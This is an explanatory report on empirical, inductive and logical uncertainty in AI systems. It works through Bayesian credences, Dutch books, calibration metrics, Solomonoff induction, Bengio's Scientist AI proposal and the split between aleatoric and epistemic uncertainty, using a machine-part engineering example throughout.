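# Inductive, logical and empirical uncertainty in AI systems

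## Three kinds of uncertainty and how they are measured

An AI system is uncertain when it must answer a question or choose an action while something the answer depends on is unresolved. The system may lack a fact about the world. It may have data that fit several general rules and no way yet to tell which is right. Or it may have all the information it needs but not have worked out the answer. Statisticians, philosophers, logicians and machine-learning researchers have built tools for handling these kinds of uncertainty, mostly in separate literatures, and they often use the same word for different things.

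*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a dialogue in which an early ChatGPT named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, then switched back, though neither is a mammal. An intuitive remedy is to build systems that "know what they don't know", such as a chatbot that shows a confidence score beside each answer. However, users cannot tell from a low score alone what would raise it.

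Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant whether a machine part will hold under its working load. Nobody has inspected the batch of metal the part came from, so it may contain a flaw. The formula for the metal's strength comes from a few tests, none of them on this alloy, and other formulas would fit the results about as well. The assistant also hasn't run the stress calculation, although it has the equations and all the inputs.

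The doubt about the batch is *empirical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about a particular fact that nobody has observed. An inspection would settle it. The doubt about the formula is *inductive uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which general rule holds when several fit the data so far. More tests would narrow it, but no single measurement would settle it, because a rule also covers parts that nobody has made yet. The doubt about the stress figure is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from existing beliefs, or about the output of a known computation that has not been run. Removing it takes computing time but no new observations.

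Logical uncertainty is the least familiar of the three kinds. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use a thought experiment to distinguish it from empirical uncertainty. A ball drops into a closed box, runs through a Rube Goldberg machine (a complicated chain of levers and ramps) and leaves by one of two chutes. An observer who does not know which machine is in the box is empirically uncertain about which chute the ball will take. Another observer may have the complete plans but still be logically uncertain, because the machine is too complex to trace.

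*Can machines be uncertain?* (Rosa, 2026) distinguishes being uncertain from having inconclusive evidence. A person can be completely sure that aliens exist even though their evidence leaves the question open. Similarly, an assistant's test records might leave the formula in doubt while the assistant reports flatly that the part will hold. Rosa does not require consciousness for uncertainty, but does require that the stored doubt affect what the system does. For example, a system that stores a sentence with the number 0.9 attached should return 0.1 when asked about the sentence's negation. If it returned 1, it would be storing a number without being uncertain.

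### Names that do not line up

Writers on logical uncertainty usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty rather than three, grouping uncertainty about general rules and uncertainty about particular facts together as "empirical" uncertainty. For example, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that knows the true physics of its universe and the initial conditions, and calls it empirically certain, though it remains logically uncertain about most of what follows. The physics is a set of general rules and the initial conditions are particular facts, but the difference does not matter for the paper's purpose.

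"Inductive uncertainty" has no settled definition. *Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents playing the video game Minecraft, uses the term much as this report does, for the doubt that arises when an agent generalises from limited observations. For example, if every cave so far has held something hostile, the next may too. The paper's example of "deductive uncertainty", however, is empirical rather than logical. The agent knows the rule "if wood is available, then a wooden tool can be ..." but does not know whether there is any wood. The deduction is trivial, and the agent lacks only a fact about the game world.

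Machine-learning researchers mostly use another pair of terms. They attribute *aleatoric* uncertainty in a prediction to randomness in the data source, and *epistemic* uncertainty to the model's lack of knowledge. The boundary between the two depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the uncertainty then counts as epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about prediction tasks, where more examples of the same sort don't reduce aleatoric uncertainty but measuring an additional feature of each example can. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

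| Open question about the part | Term used here | Usual term among writers on logical uncertainty | Place in the aleatoric/epistemic pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this batch sound? | Empirical | Empirical | Aleatoric if the model treats flaws as random scatter, epistemic if it includes inspection results |
| Does the formula apply to this alloy? | Inductive | Empirical | Mostly epistemic; scatter around the right formula is aleatoric |
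| What stress will the calculation give? | Logical | Logical | Epistemic if that means any lack of knowledge; no clear place if it means what more data would shrink |

In *Types of uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler (2013) add uncertainty about values, meaning exactly how good or bad an outcome would be, and uncertainty about which possibilities exist. They argue that neither can be reduced to empirical uncertainty without making that uncertainty more severe.

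### Credences and how evidence changes them

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a statement, written as a number from 0 to 1. Credences are *coherent* when they obey the probability axioms. For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, the axioms require that no credence is negative, that the credences over the whole list sum to 1, and that the credence in a statement is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. A logical truth is true in every possibility, so its credence must be 1.

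A bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it. The possibilities are the fair coin landing heads (0.25), the fair coin landing tails (0.25) and the two-headed coin landing heads (0.5), so the credence in heads is 0.75.

One traditional argument for obeying the probability axioms appeals to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an agent with credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. This agent will pay 75 dollars for a bet that returns 100 if the statement is true, and 30 dollars for one that returns 100 if it is false. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the agent spends 105 dollars and is certain to get back only 100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

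*Conditional probability* is the credence in one statement on the supposition of another: P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e). In the bag, the probability of the two-headed coin given heads is 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. Since P(h and e) also equals P(e | h) × P(h), substitution gives *Bayes's theorem*:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e a piece of evidence. For the two-headed coin after a head, the theorem gives 1 × 0.5 / 0.75, again two thirds. The credence of 0.5 before the toss is the *prior*, and the credence of two thirds after it is the *posterior*. To get from the prior to the posterior, the reasoner *conditionalises*, setting the credence in the possibility that the toss ruled out to 0 and scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1.

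*Entropy* measures the average uncertainty in a whole distribution. Its formula, in bits, is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). Before the toss, the entropy of the coin's identity is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and the entropy of the toss is 0.81 bits, since heads has probability 0.75 and tails 0.25. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one variable lowers the entropy of another. Its formula is I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. Once the coin is known, the entropy of the toss is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it is two-headed, an average of 0.5. The mutual information between coin and toss is therefore 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The most common way of separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty uses a formula of this form.

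The bag example makes induction look easier than it is, because the bag's composition fixes the prior. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's harder example, a researcher has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Coherence and conditionalisation do not determine whether credence that the next raven will be black should rise, because it rises under some coherent priors and stays the same or falls under others. Something beyond the axioms has to supply the prior. An assistant could likewise be perfectly coherent and become no more confident about an alloy after a run of successful tests on similar ones.

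### Why coherence requires logical omniscience

With logical uncertainty the trouble is the reverse: the axioms fix too much. The argument takes four steps.

1. Give credence 1 to each axiom of arithmetic. Any proof of a theorem t uses finitely many of them; call their conjunction a. Each axiom has credence 0 of being false, so the credence that at least one is false cannot exceed a sum of zeros, and P(a) = 1.
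2. Because a proves t, the statement "a and not t" is a contradiction. It is true in no possibility and gets credence 0.
3. If a is true, it is true either with t or without it, so P(a) = P(a and t) + P(a and not t) = P(a and t). That cannot be larger than P(t), which must therefore be 1.
4. A finite calculation settles any given digit of pi. Arithmetic thus proves either that the digit is odd or that it is even, and "it is odd" must have credence 1 or 0 accordingly.

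*Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, uses the example of the googolth digit (position 10^100). Intuitively, the credence that it is odd should be 0.5, but coherence forbids this. The argument depends mainly on giving credence 0 to "a and not t". A reasoner who has not found the proof of t from a cannot tell that this statement is contradictory, yet the axioms of probability allow no other credence.

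The assumption that whoever knows something knows all its consequences is called *logical omniscience*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, which concerned knowledge rather than degrees of belief. The statistician L. J. Savage raised it for probability with the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires that person to compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, replied that the difficulty is entirely general and not specific to digits.

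Assigning each parity a probability of 0.5 does not work either. One of the two parities is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies anything, including, in Bloom and Demski's example, that the bettor wins a billion dollars. A bettor who gives the false parity a probability of 0.5 would then conclude that the bet is worth at least half a billion dollars, which is absurd.

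Logical uncertainty also causes problems outside mathematics. Bayes's theorem requires P(e | h), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, so a reasoner must work out what the hypothesis predicts. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who does not know a belief's consequences cannot tell how much credit the belief deserves when a prediction comes true. The assistant has this problem whenever a test result arrives before it has worked out what each rival formula implied for that test. Its inductive uncertainty then persists because of its logical uncertainty, and further testing will not help until it works out those implications.

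Even a very small calculation can leave a system uncertain until it is done. Rosa describes a system that holds credences of 0.9 and 0.8 in two independent claims. Coherence requires it to have a credence of 0.72 in both immediately, but an actual machine has to multiply first, and Rosa calls its uncertainty about the pair "implicit" until it does. Assuming that the result is available immediately is harmless for a single product, but for a stress calculation that takes hours, it hides what the engineer wants to know. Theories of credence in unproved statements begin by relaxing this assumption.

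### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Coherence requires only that credences agree with one another. A forecaster can be coherent and still wrong about nearly everything, so researchers also compare credences with what turns out to be true. A system shows *calibration* if statements it gives credence p turn out true in a share p of cases. For example, four in five of the answers it holds at 0.8 should be right. Checking this requires knowing which statements are true. An inspection settles that for the batch and a finished computation settles it for the stress figure, but a general rule is never conclusively confirmed, so credence in it can be tested only indirectly, through the rule's predictions.

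Suppose a chatbot answers five questions. It assigns a credence of 0.9 to two answers, which are right, and 0.6 to the other three, which are wrong.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between credence and outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Here it is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36) / 5 = 0.22. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. A card game in *Embedded Agency* shows why the distance is squared. Bob states a probability p that Alice's card is high, and loses (1 − p)² if it is and p² if it is not. If his real credence is q, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. This makes the rule a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting their real credence.

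Even if Bob honestly reports his probability q, he expects to lose q(1 − q), the variance of the outcome. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) generalizes this by defining the uncertainty in a set of beliefs as the loss a reasoner with those beliefs expects after choosing the best available action. A squared penalty gives variance, and a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome gives entropy. Two people who face different penalties can therefore measure the uncertainty in the same beliefs differently without either being mistaken.

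*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures only calibration. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins by credence, finds the gap between the average credence and the share of true answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The chatbot's gap is 0.1 in the upper bin and 0.6 in the lower, so its ECE is (2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.40. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and would be 0.32 if all five answers were in one bin. It is also unreliable on so few cases, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave three independent answers a credence of 0.6 would get all three wrong about 6% of the time.

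*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the credences. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher credence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The chatbot's two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer received the higher credence in all six, so the chatbot's AUROC is 1.

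| Credences in the same five answers | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |

The chatbot thus ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. A forecaster who says 0.4 every time has no calibration error, since two answers in five are right, but doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The chatbot's fault is easier to fix, because relabelling cannot turn five identical numbers into a ranking. If the answers the chatbot gives at 0.6 are regularly wrong, an engineer can relabel 0.6 as 0.1, as in the bottom row, without changing the ranking. This requires a record of past outcomes and works only as long as new questions resemble the old ones.

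## The Bayesian view that one probability distribution covers everything unknown

The Bayesian view is that the three kinds of uncertainty need no separate treatment. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s argued that a probability measures one reasoner's degree of belief, and that all uncertainty is the reasoner's lack of information, whatever that information is about. The engineer's assistant therefore needs a single distribution over every way things might be, covering the batch, the formula and the stress figure, and should conditionalise on whatever it learns.

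The practical argument for a single distribution is that the engineer has only one decision to make. Suppose the part will hold if and only if the batch is sound, the formula applies and the stress stays under the limit, and the assistant's credences in these are 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9. If the three are independent, its credence that the part will hold is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.68. An assistant that kept its doubts on three different scales would have to convert them to a common scale before combining them, and Bayesians think probability is the only sensible common scale.

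### Betting and preference

De Finetti treated a credence as a fair price, one at which the agent is equally willing to buy or sell a bet. The agent who spent 105 dollars to get back 100 had broken one axiom of probability, and a bookmaker can exploit violations of the others in the same way.

Suppose the assistant gives credence 0.2 to a casting flaw and 0.3 to a machining flaw, knows that a part never has both, and gives only 0.4 to "one or the other". The bookmaker sells it a ticket on each flaw, for 20 and 30 dollars, that pays 100 dollars if that flaw is present. The bookmaker also buys from it, for 40 dollars, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if either flaw is present. If there is a flaw, the assistant collects 100 dollars on one ticket and pays out 100 on another, and if there is no flaw, no ticket pays. Either way, it has spent 50 dollars and received 40, so it loses 10. If it priced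 the "one or the other" ticket above 50 dollars, the bookmaker would reverse the trades, so only a price of 50 avoids a sure loss, as the addition rule requires.

A bet on a conditional credence is void if the condition fails. Suppose the assistant gives 0.5 to the part passing inspection and 0.4 to the part both passing and holding. Its credence that the part will hold, given that it passes, should be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, but it quotes 0.6. The bookmaker then proposes three trades at the assistant's own prices.

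| The assistant's trade | Cash now | Passes and holds | Passes and breaks | Fails inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a $100 ticket on "holds", refundable if the part fails inspection | +60 | −100 | 0 | −60 |
| Buys a $100 ticket on "passes and holds" | −40 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells a $60 ticket on "passes" | +30 | −60 | −60 | 0 |
| Final balance, including cash | | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief over time. If someone plans to respond to evidence by any rule other than conditionalising, a bookmaker who knows the plan can guarantee that they lose money by offering them bets before and after the evidence arrives.

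Coherent agents cannot be made to lose for certain, and the argument would show little if they could. Each ticket at its fair price has an expected profit of zero under a coherent agent's own credences, and so does any finite collection of such tickets. A collection that lost money in every possibility would have a negative expected profit.

The argument rests on several assumptions. The agent must name one price at which it will both buy and sell a bet, though a cautious agent might buy at 20 dollars and sell only at 40. It must value a package of bets at the sum of their separate values, which is plausible for small stakes but not for ruinous ones. It must also be willing to bet at all. Ramsey's defenders reply that the agent is inconsistent even if nobody ever offers it a bet, because it puts two values on the same thing when it is described in two ways. They see the bookmaker as only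 a device for exposing this inconsistency.

The most important assumption here is logical omniscience, which is built into the argument's use of the word "certain". Suppose the assistant pays 30 dollars for a ticket on "the stress exceeds the limit" when its own equations imply that it doesn't. The ticket can't pay out, so the loss is certain under the argument's definition, even though the assistant has not run the calculation that would reveal it. Excusing the assistant would require redefining a certain loss as a loss in every case that the assistant can recognise as possible. This would extend the calculus to mathematics that the assistant has not finished working out, but it brings difficulties of its own.

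Ramsey and Savage gave arguments that do not involve bookmakers. Savage laid down axioms for preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts. One is the sure-thing principle: someone who prefers act f to act g supposing that an event happens, and also supposing that it does not, should prefer f without knowing which is true. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms ranks acts by expected utility, and that exactly one probability distribution fits the ranking. The agent no longer has to value each extra dollar equally, but must be able to rank every pair of acts, however fanciful. Views that replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions start by rejecting this requirement.

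These arguments make a strong case for the form credences should take, at least for agents who can tell what is possible. They do not determine the choice of prior, as the raven example showed.

### Learning a rate from ten trials

Suppose that 8 of 10 test parts held. De Finetti's approach to such data assumes only that the order of the results does not matter to the reasoner. He proved that if this is true of an infinite sequence of trials, the reasoner's credences are the same as those of someone who believes in a fixed but unknown success rate and has a prior over it. The reasoner's credences about particular parts therefore express any uncertainty about the general rule, so inductive uncertainty needs no separate theory.

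A uniform prior on the rate θ gives equal weight to every value between 0 and 1. The probability of 8 successes and 2 failures in a given order is θ⁸(1 − θ)². Because the prior is constant, the posterior is proportional to this expression, which makes it a Beta(9, 3) distribution. In general, the density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), with mean a / (a + b) and variance ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)). The mean here is 9/12, so the credence that the next part will hold is 0.75.

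Score the next trial as 1 if the part holds and 0 if it breaks. Its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which splits into two parts:

Var(next trial) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The term E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance that would remain, on average, for someone who knew the rate. It comes from chance and equals 0.173. The term Var(θ) comes from not knowing the rate and equals 27 / (144 × 13), or 0.014. If there were a hundred times as many trials with the same success rate, the total variance would barely change, but Var(θ) would fall almost to zero.

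| Data | Posterior | Mean | Total variance | From chance | From not knowing the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | Beta(9, 3) | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0.173 | 0.014 |
| 800 of 1,000 | Beta(801, 201) | 0.799 | 0.1604 | 0.1602 | 0.00016 |

With a uniform prior, the share of the variance that comes from not knowing the rate is 1 / (n + 3) after n trials, whatever the results. It is about 8% after 10 trials and 0.1% after 1,000.

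The distribution reflects how well-founded a probability of 0.75 is when several outcomes depend on the same unknown rate. For a single part, the common complaint is right that one number can't distinguish a well-founded 0.75 from a guess. But if the engineer needs ten parts to hold and knows that the rate is 0.75, the chance that all ten do is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. Under Beta(9, 3), which also has a mean of 0.75, the chance is 12.4%, because the rate may be well above 0.75, and a higher rate makes every part more likely to hold.

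The prior matters less as data accumulate. A sceptic who starts from Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 0.2, has a credence of only 0.5 after 8 successes in 10 trials. After 800 in 1,000, the sceptic is at 0.794, against 0.799 for the uniform prior. However, this agreement depends on both reasoners treating the trials as interchangeable. If all thousand tests were on steel and the new part is made of a different alloy, the posterior variance of 0.00016 applies only to steel. A careful Bayesian would include the possibility that the new alloy has a different success rate, and the tests on steel would not remove that uncertainty. A model that leaves out the true possibility altogether is misspecified, and updating within the model cannot correct this, however much data there is.

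### Solomonoff induction

A success rate is a very simple rule. For rules in general, Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s to use every computer program as a hypothesis and to give shorter programs more weight. Imagine feeding coin tosses to a universal computer (one that can run any program) as its input. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff's prior probability for a sequence x is the chance that the computer's output starts with x:

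M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The reasoner's probability for a given next bit is M of the sequence with that bit appended, divided by M of the sequence so far. Programs that disagree with the data drop out of the sum. If "print 01 forever" and "print 01 fifty times, then only 1s" both fit the data, and the second program is 20 bits longer, its initial weight is about a millionth of the first's.

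The attraction of this prior is a bound on its total error. Suppose a computable random process μ generates the data, and the shortest description of μ takes K bits. Then M gives every sequence at least about 2^(−K) times the probability that μ gives it, so the logarithm of the ratio between them never exceeds K × ln 2. This logarithm is a sum with one term per prediction, and on average each term is at least twice the squared gap between the two predictions. Therefore, apart from a constant that depends on the computer:

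Σ E[(M's prediction − μ's prediction)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

For a process with a 100-bit description, the squared errors sum to at most about 35 over an endless sequence, so the expected number of predictions off by more than 0.1 is below about 3,500. The reasoner needs to know only that the process is computable. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, so one could fall on the part the engineer is asking about.

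The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Putting an interpreter in front of a program lets it run on a different universal machine, so lengths differ by at most the length of the interpreter. An interpreter of 1,000 bits can add about 350 to the error bound and change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^1000. Someone could design a machine on which a favourite theory takes a single bit. Defenders reply that natural programming languages have short interpreters for one another, though there is no agreed definition of "natural".

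No machine can compute M either. Doing so would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will print anything more. A computer can run more and more programs and add their contributions to the sum, but it can't determine how far the total still is from M. Moreover, no computable predictor can have Solomonoff's guarantee. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability (choosing 0 in a tie). The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor does badly on it forever.

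Solomonoff induction therefore deals with inductive uncertainty by assuming there is no logical uncertainty, since the ideal reasoner already knows the output of every program it weighs. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, uses the same weighting to choose actions. *Embedded Agency* points out that AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, whereas a real agent is part of its environment and too small to store even one complete hypothesis about it. Hutter also described a version that limits programs to length ℓ and running time t, but each step takes on the order of t × 2^ℓ computing time. For programs of 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times t.

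The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes lists of open research problems. Its *Learning Theory* includes the problem of finding a computable prior that still favours simplicity and under which the time needed for optimal planning grows only polynomially with the length of the description.

### No free lunch

A prior that favours short programs clearly makes assumptions, but a seemingly neutral prior that gives every possible sequence of results the same credence prevents learning from experience. Suppose eleven parts will each either hold or break, so that 2,048 sequences are possible, and a reasoner gives each the same credence. After the first ten parts, two sequences remain, one in which the eleventh part holds and one in which it breaks, and they still have equal credence. The reasoner's credence that the eleventh part will hold is therefore 0.5 whether eight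 of the first ten parts held or all ten did.

The uniform prior over rates is not neutral in this sense. It gives a credence of 1/12 to the sequence in which all eleven parts hold and 1/5,544 to any particular sequence with five successes. This strong bias towards lopsided sequences makes learning possible.

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem generalises the point. Averaged over all possible functions from inputs to outputs, with equal weight on each, every learning method has the same expected error on inputs it has not seen, so a method that does better than another on some functions must do worse on others. A system can therefore learn from experience only if its prior gives some functions more weight than others, which is an assumption about the world that could be wrong.

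The theorem does only limited damage to the Bayesian view. Equal weight on every function is itself a prior, and an odd one, since almost all functions have no pattern. For example, fewer than one in a thousand long strings of bits can be compressed by more than ten bits. Nobody believes that metals behave so randomly. Solomonoff's bound is also consistent with the theorem, because it is useful only for processes with fairly short descriptions. But the theorem does rule out defending a prior on the ground that it follows from coherence or ignorance alone. Its defender must also argue for an assumption about the world, such as that it is simple.

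Ordinary neural networks also depend on prior assumptions, although these are not written down as a prior would be in a Bayesian system. AISI notes that infinitely many functions can match the training data and differ elsewhere, and that the architecture, optimiser and other settings determine which one a network learns.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious current attempt to build such a system is "Scientist AI", a programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training makes systems overconfident. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, a network that assigns all its probability to the other scores just as well on the usual training objectives as one that gives weight to both. They want a system that reports the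 probability of harm averaged over both explanations.

The design has two components. A world model generates theories that explain the data, with a prior that falls exponentially with a theory's length, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The paper's example is Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, although no computer can play it perfectly. Similarly, someone may know a physical law and still face an intractable calculation. The inference machine would train on synthetic examples from the world model, so its accuracy would be limited more by computing power than by the supply of real data. This accuracy is relative to the theories, which must still come from evidence.

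Computing a theory's posterior probability exactly requires a sum over all theories, and there are far too many to list. The proposed solution is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a neural network that builds an object in steps, for example by adding one cause-and-effect link at a time. Training adjusts the probabilities of the steps until the network produces each finished theory with a frequency proportional to its prior times its likelihood. This needs only the relative sizes of these products. Suppose the products for three formulas are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, and only the second formula predicts that the part will break. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would produce that formula 30% of the time, giving a 0.3 chance of breakage, whereas a system that kept only the most probable formula would report no risk.

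*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. Its Predictor assigns probabilities to statements in natural language, mathematics or code. Before training, a process called contextualization separates direct measurements, proofs and program outputs from reports of what people have said. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the fact that someone made the claim is recorded in the data, and the claim itself remains a hypothesis for the Predictor to assess. The Predictor can answer a question directly or average over possible explanations suggested by a second network, the Explainer.

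So far the results are mainly mathematical. The paper proves that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. This bound is useful only if both numbers are small, which the authors argue but do not prove. They also prove that, with enough training, the Predictor will rarely be confident where the true posterior is not. But this follows almost immediately from their assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior, which is the hard part. The framework also requires the hypotheses to include at least one correct causal model, and the authors give requirements for contextualization rather than a finished algorithm. The 2025 paper acknowledges that researchers had tried the sampling methods only on short theories in narrow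 domains.

In the 2026 paper, the Predictor's target is the exact posterior, which is determined by the prior and the data and gives proven theorems probability 1. But the Predictor has limited computing power, so its estimate of the posterior will often be uncertain. If it answers 0.7, the evidence may support 0.7, or the Predictor may not have fully computed what the evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this computational uncertainty to future work. The single target distribution therefore covers empirical and inductive uncertainty, but much of the logical uncertainty is in the difference between the Predictor's estimates and the posterior.

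No one has yet tested a full Scientist AI, but *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven ordinary language models already have the consistency that a Scientist AI is meant to have. In one task, a model read an inspection log and, in separate conversations, gave the probability of an event, the probability of each of three possible faults, and the probability of the event given each fault. By the law of total probability, the first answer should equal the average of the event's probabilities given each fault, weighted by the probabilities of the faults. Across all tasks of this type, the mean difference between the direct answer and the weighted average was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models were less consistent, and for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a substantial part of the inconsistency persisted when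 Potash reworded the questions.

These results give mixed support for averaging over explanations. Where Gemini's two answers clashed, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller error. Averaging helps only if the probabilities being averaged are good. Even for GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model, the error against the true probability was about four times the inconsistency, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)). Training on Bengio's objective might reduce both the error and the inconsistency, but this has not yet been shown.

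Critics have also questioned whether such a system could learn causes at all. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that conditional probabilities can't identify the correct causal model unless the system acts on the world or makes causal assumptions. A commenter replies that such assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. Bengio accepted, when he argued for the approach earlier, that even infinite observational data can be consistent with several causal models. A Bayesian system should then stay uncertain among them, which is honest but may not help a scientist much. Records of past experiments would narrow the choice, so the objection is strongest for questions nobody has studied experimentally.

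Approximating the posterior is the more serious problem. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes rejecting an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts serious harm. The plausibility threshold is hard to set, because some far-fetched hypothesis will predict harm from almost any action. Some critics also doubt that sampling from a posterior would improve enough on training several networks separately and comparing their answers to be worthwhile.

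According to Bengio, slightly wrong probabilities and the inclusion of bad hypotheses mostly make the system less accurate or too cautious, whereas leaving out good hypotheses can make it confidently wrong about harm. Omissions are also the hardest errors to detect. A network that gives a hypothesis almost no probability will almost never sample it, so its own samples will not reveal the mistake. Bengio suggests searching with a more exploratory sampler and making sure that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. The system could then miss a plausible theory only if humans had missed it too.

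Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable by saying that their accuracy guarantees hold in the limit of infinite data and computation. Short of that limit, they say, the system should allow a safety margin proportional to its approximation error and decline to answer when uncertainty is large. Setting that margin requires knowing how large the error is. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists this as an open problem for GFlowNets. Nobody knows how to check efficiently how well a trained network matches its target distribution, because that distribution is too hard to sample from.

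## The machine-learning view that separates noise from lack of knowledge

Splitting predictive uncertainty into an aleatoric part (noise) and an epistemic part (lack of knowledge) helps show whether more data could change a prediction. Suppose a neural network trained on test records gives a part a 0.5 chance of holding. An engineer can use that number to decide what to do today, but may also want to know whether another month of testing would change it. If similar parts break half the time for reasons the records do not capture, more records of the same kind will leave the prediction at 0.5. If the network has seen only a few similar parts, more records could move the prediction close to 0 or 1.

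*JUCAL* compares aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to two outcomes of consulting several doctors. In the aleatoric case, all the doctors find the symptoms too unclear for a diagnosis, while in the epistemic case, each is confident of a different one. The patient is equally uncertain in both cases, but the remedies differ. In a table of test records, the engineer should add columns (features) when the aleatoric part dominates and rows (examples) when the epistemic part does.

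### The entropy decomposition

The standard formula measures how much uncertainty would remain, on average, for someone who knew which model was right:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + I(outcome; model)

The left side is the total uncertainty. Practitioners call the first term on the right aleatoric and the mutual information epistemic. For the bag with two coins, the formula splits the toss's 0.81 bits into 0.5 aleatoric and 0.31 epistemic. The variance formula for the ten test parts has the same structure but uses variance instead of entropy.

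In practice the models are usually an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately on the same task. Suppose an ensemble has two members, one predicting 0.9 and the other 0.1. Each prediction has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both members predict 0.5, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero.

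| Models' predictions | Average | Total (bits) | "Aleatoric" | "Epistemic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every value from 0 to 1, equally weighted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any collection of models, however bad. Whether its two terms measure noise and lack of knowledge depends on where the models come from and on what "lack of knowledge" means.

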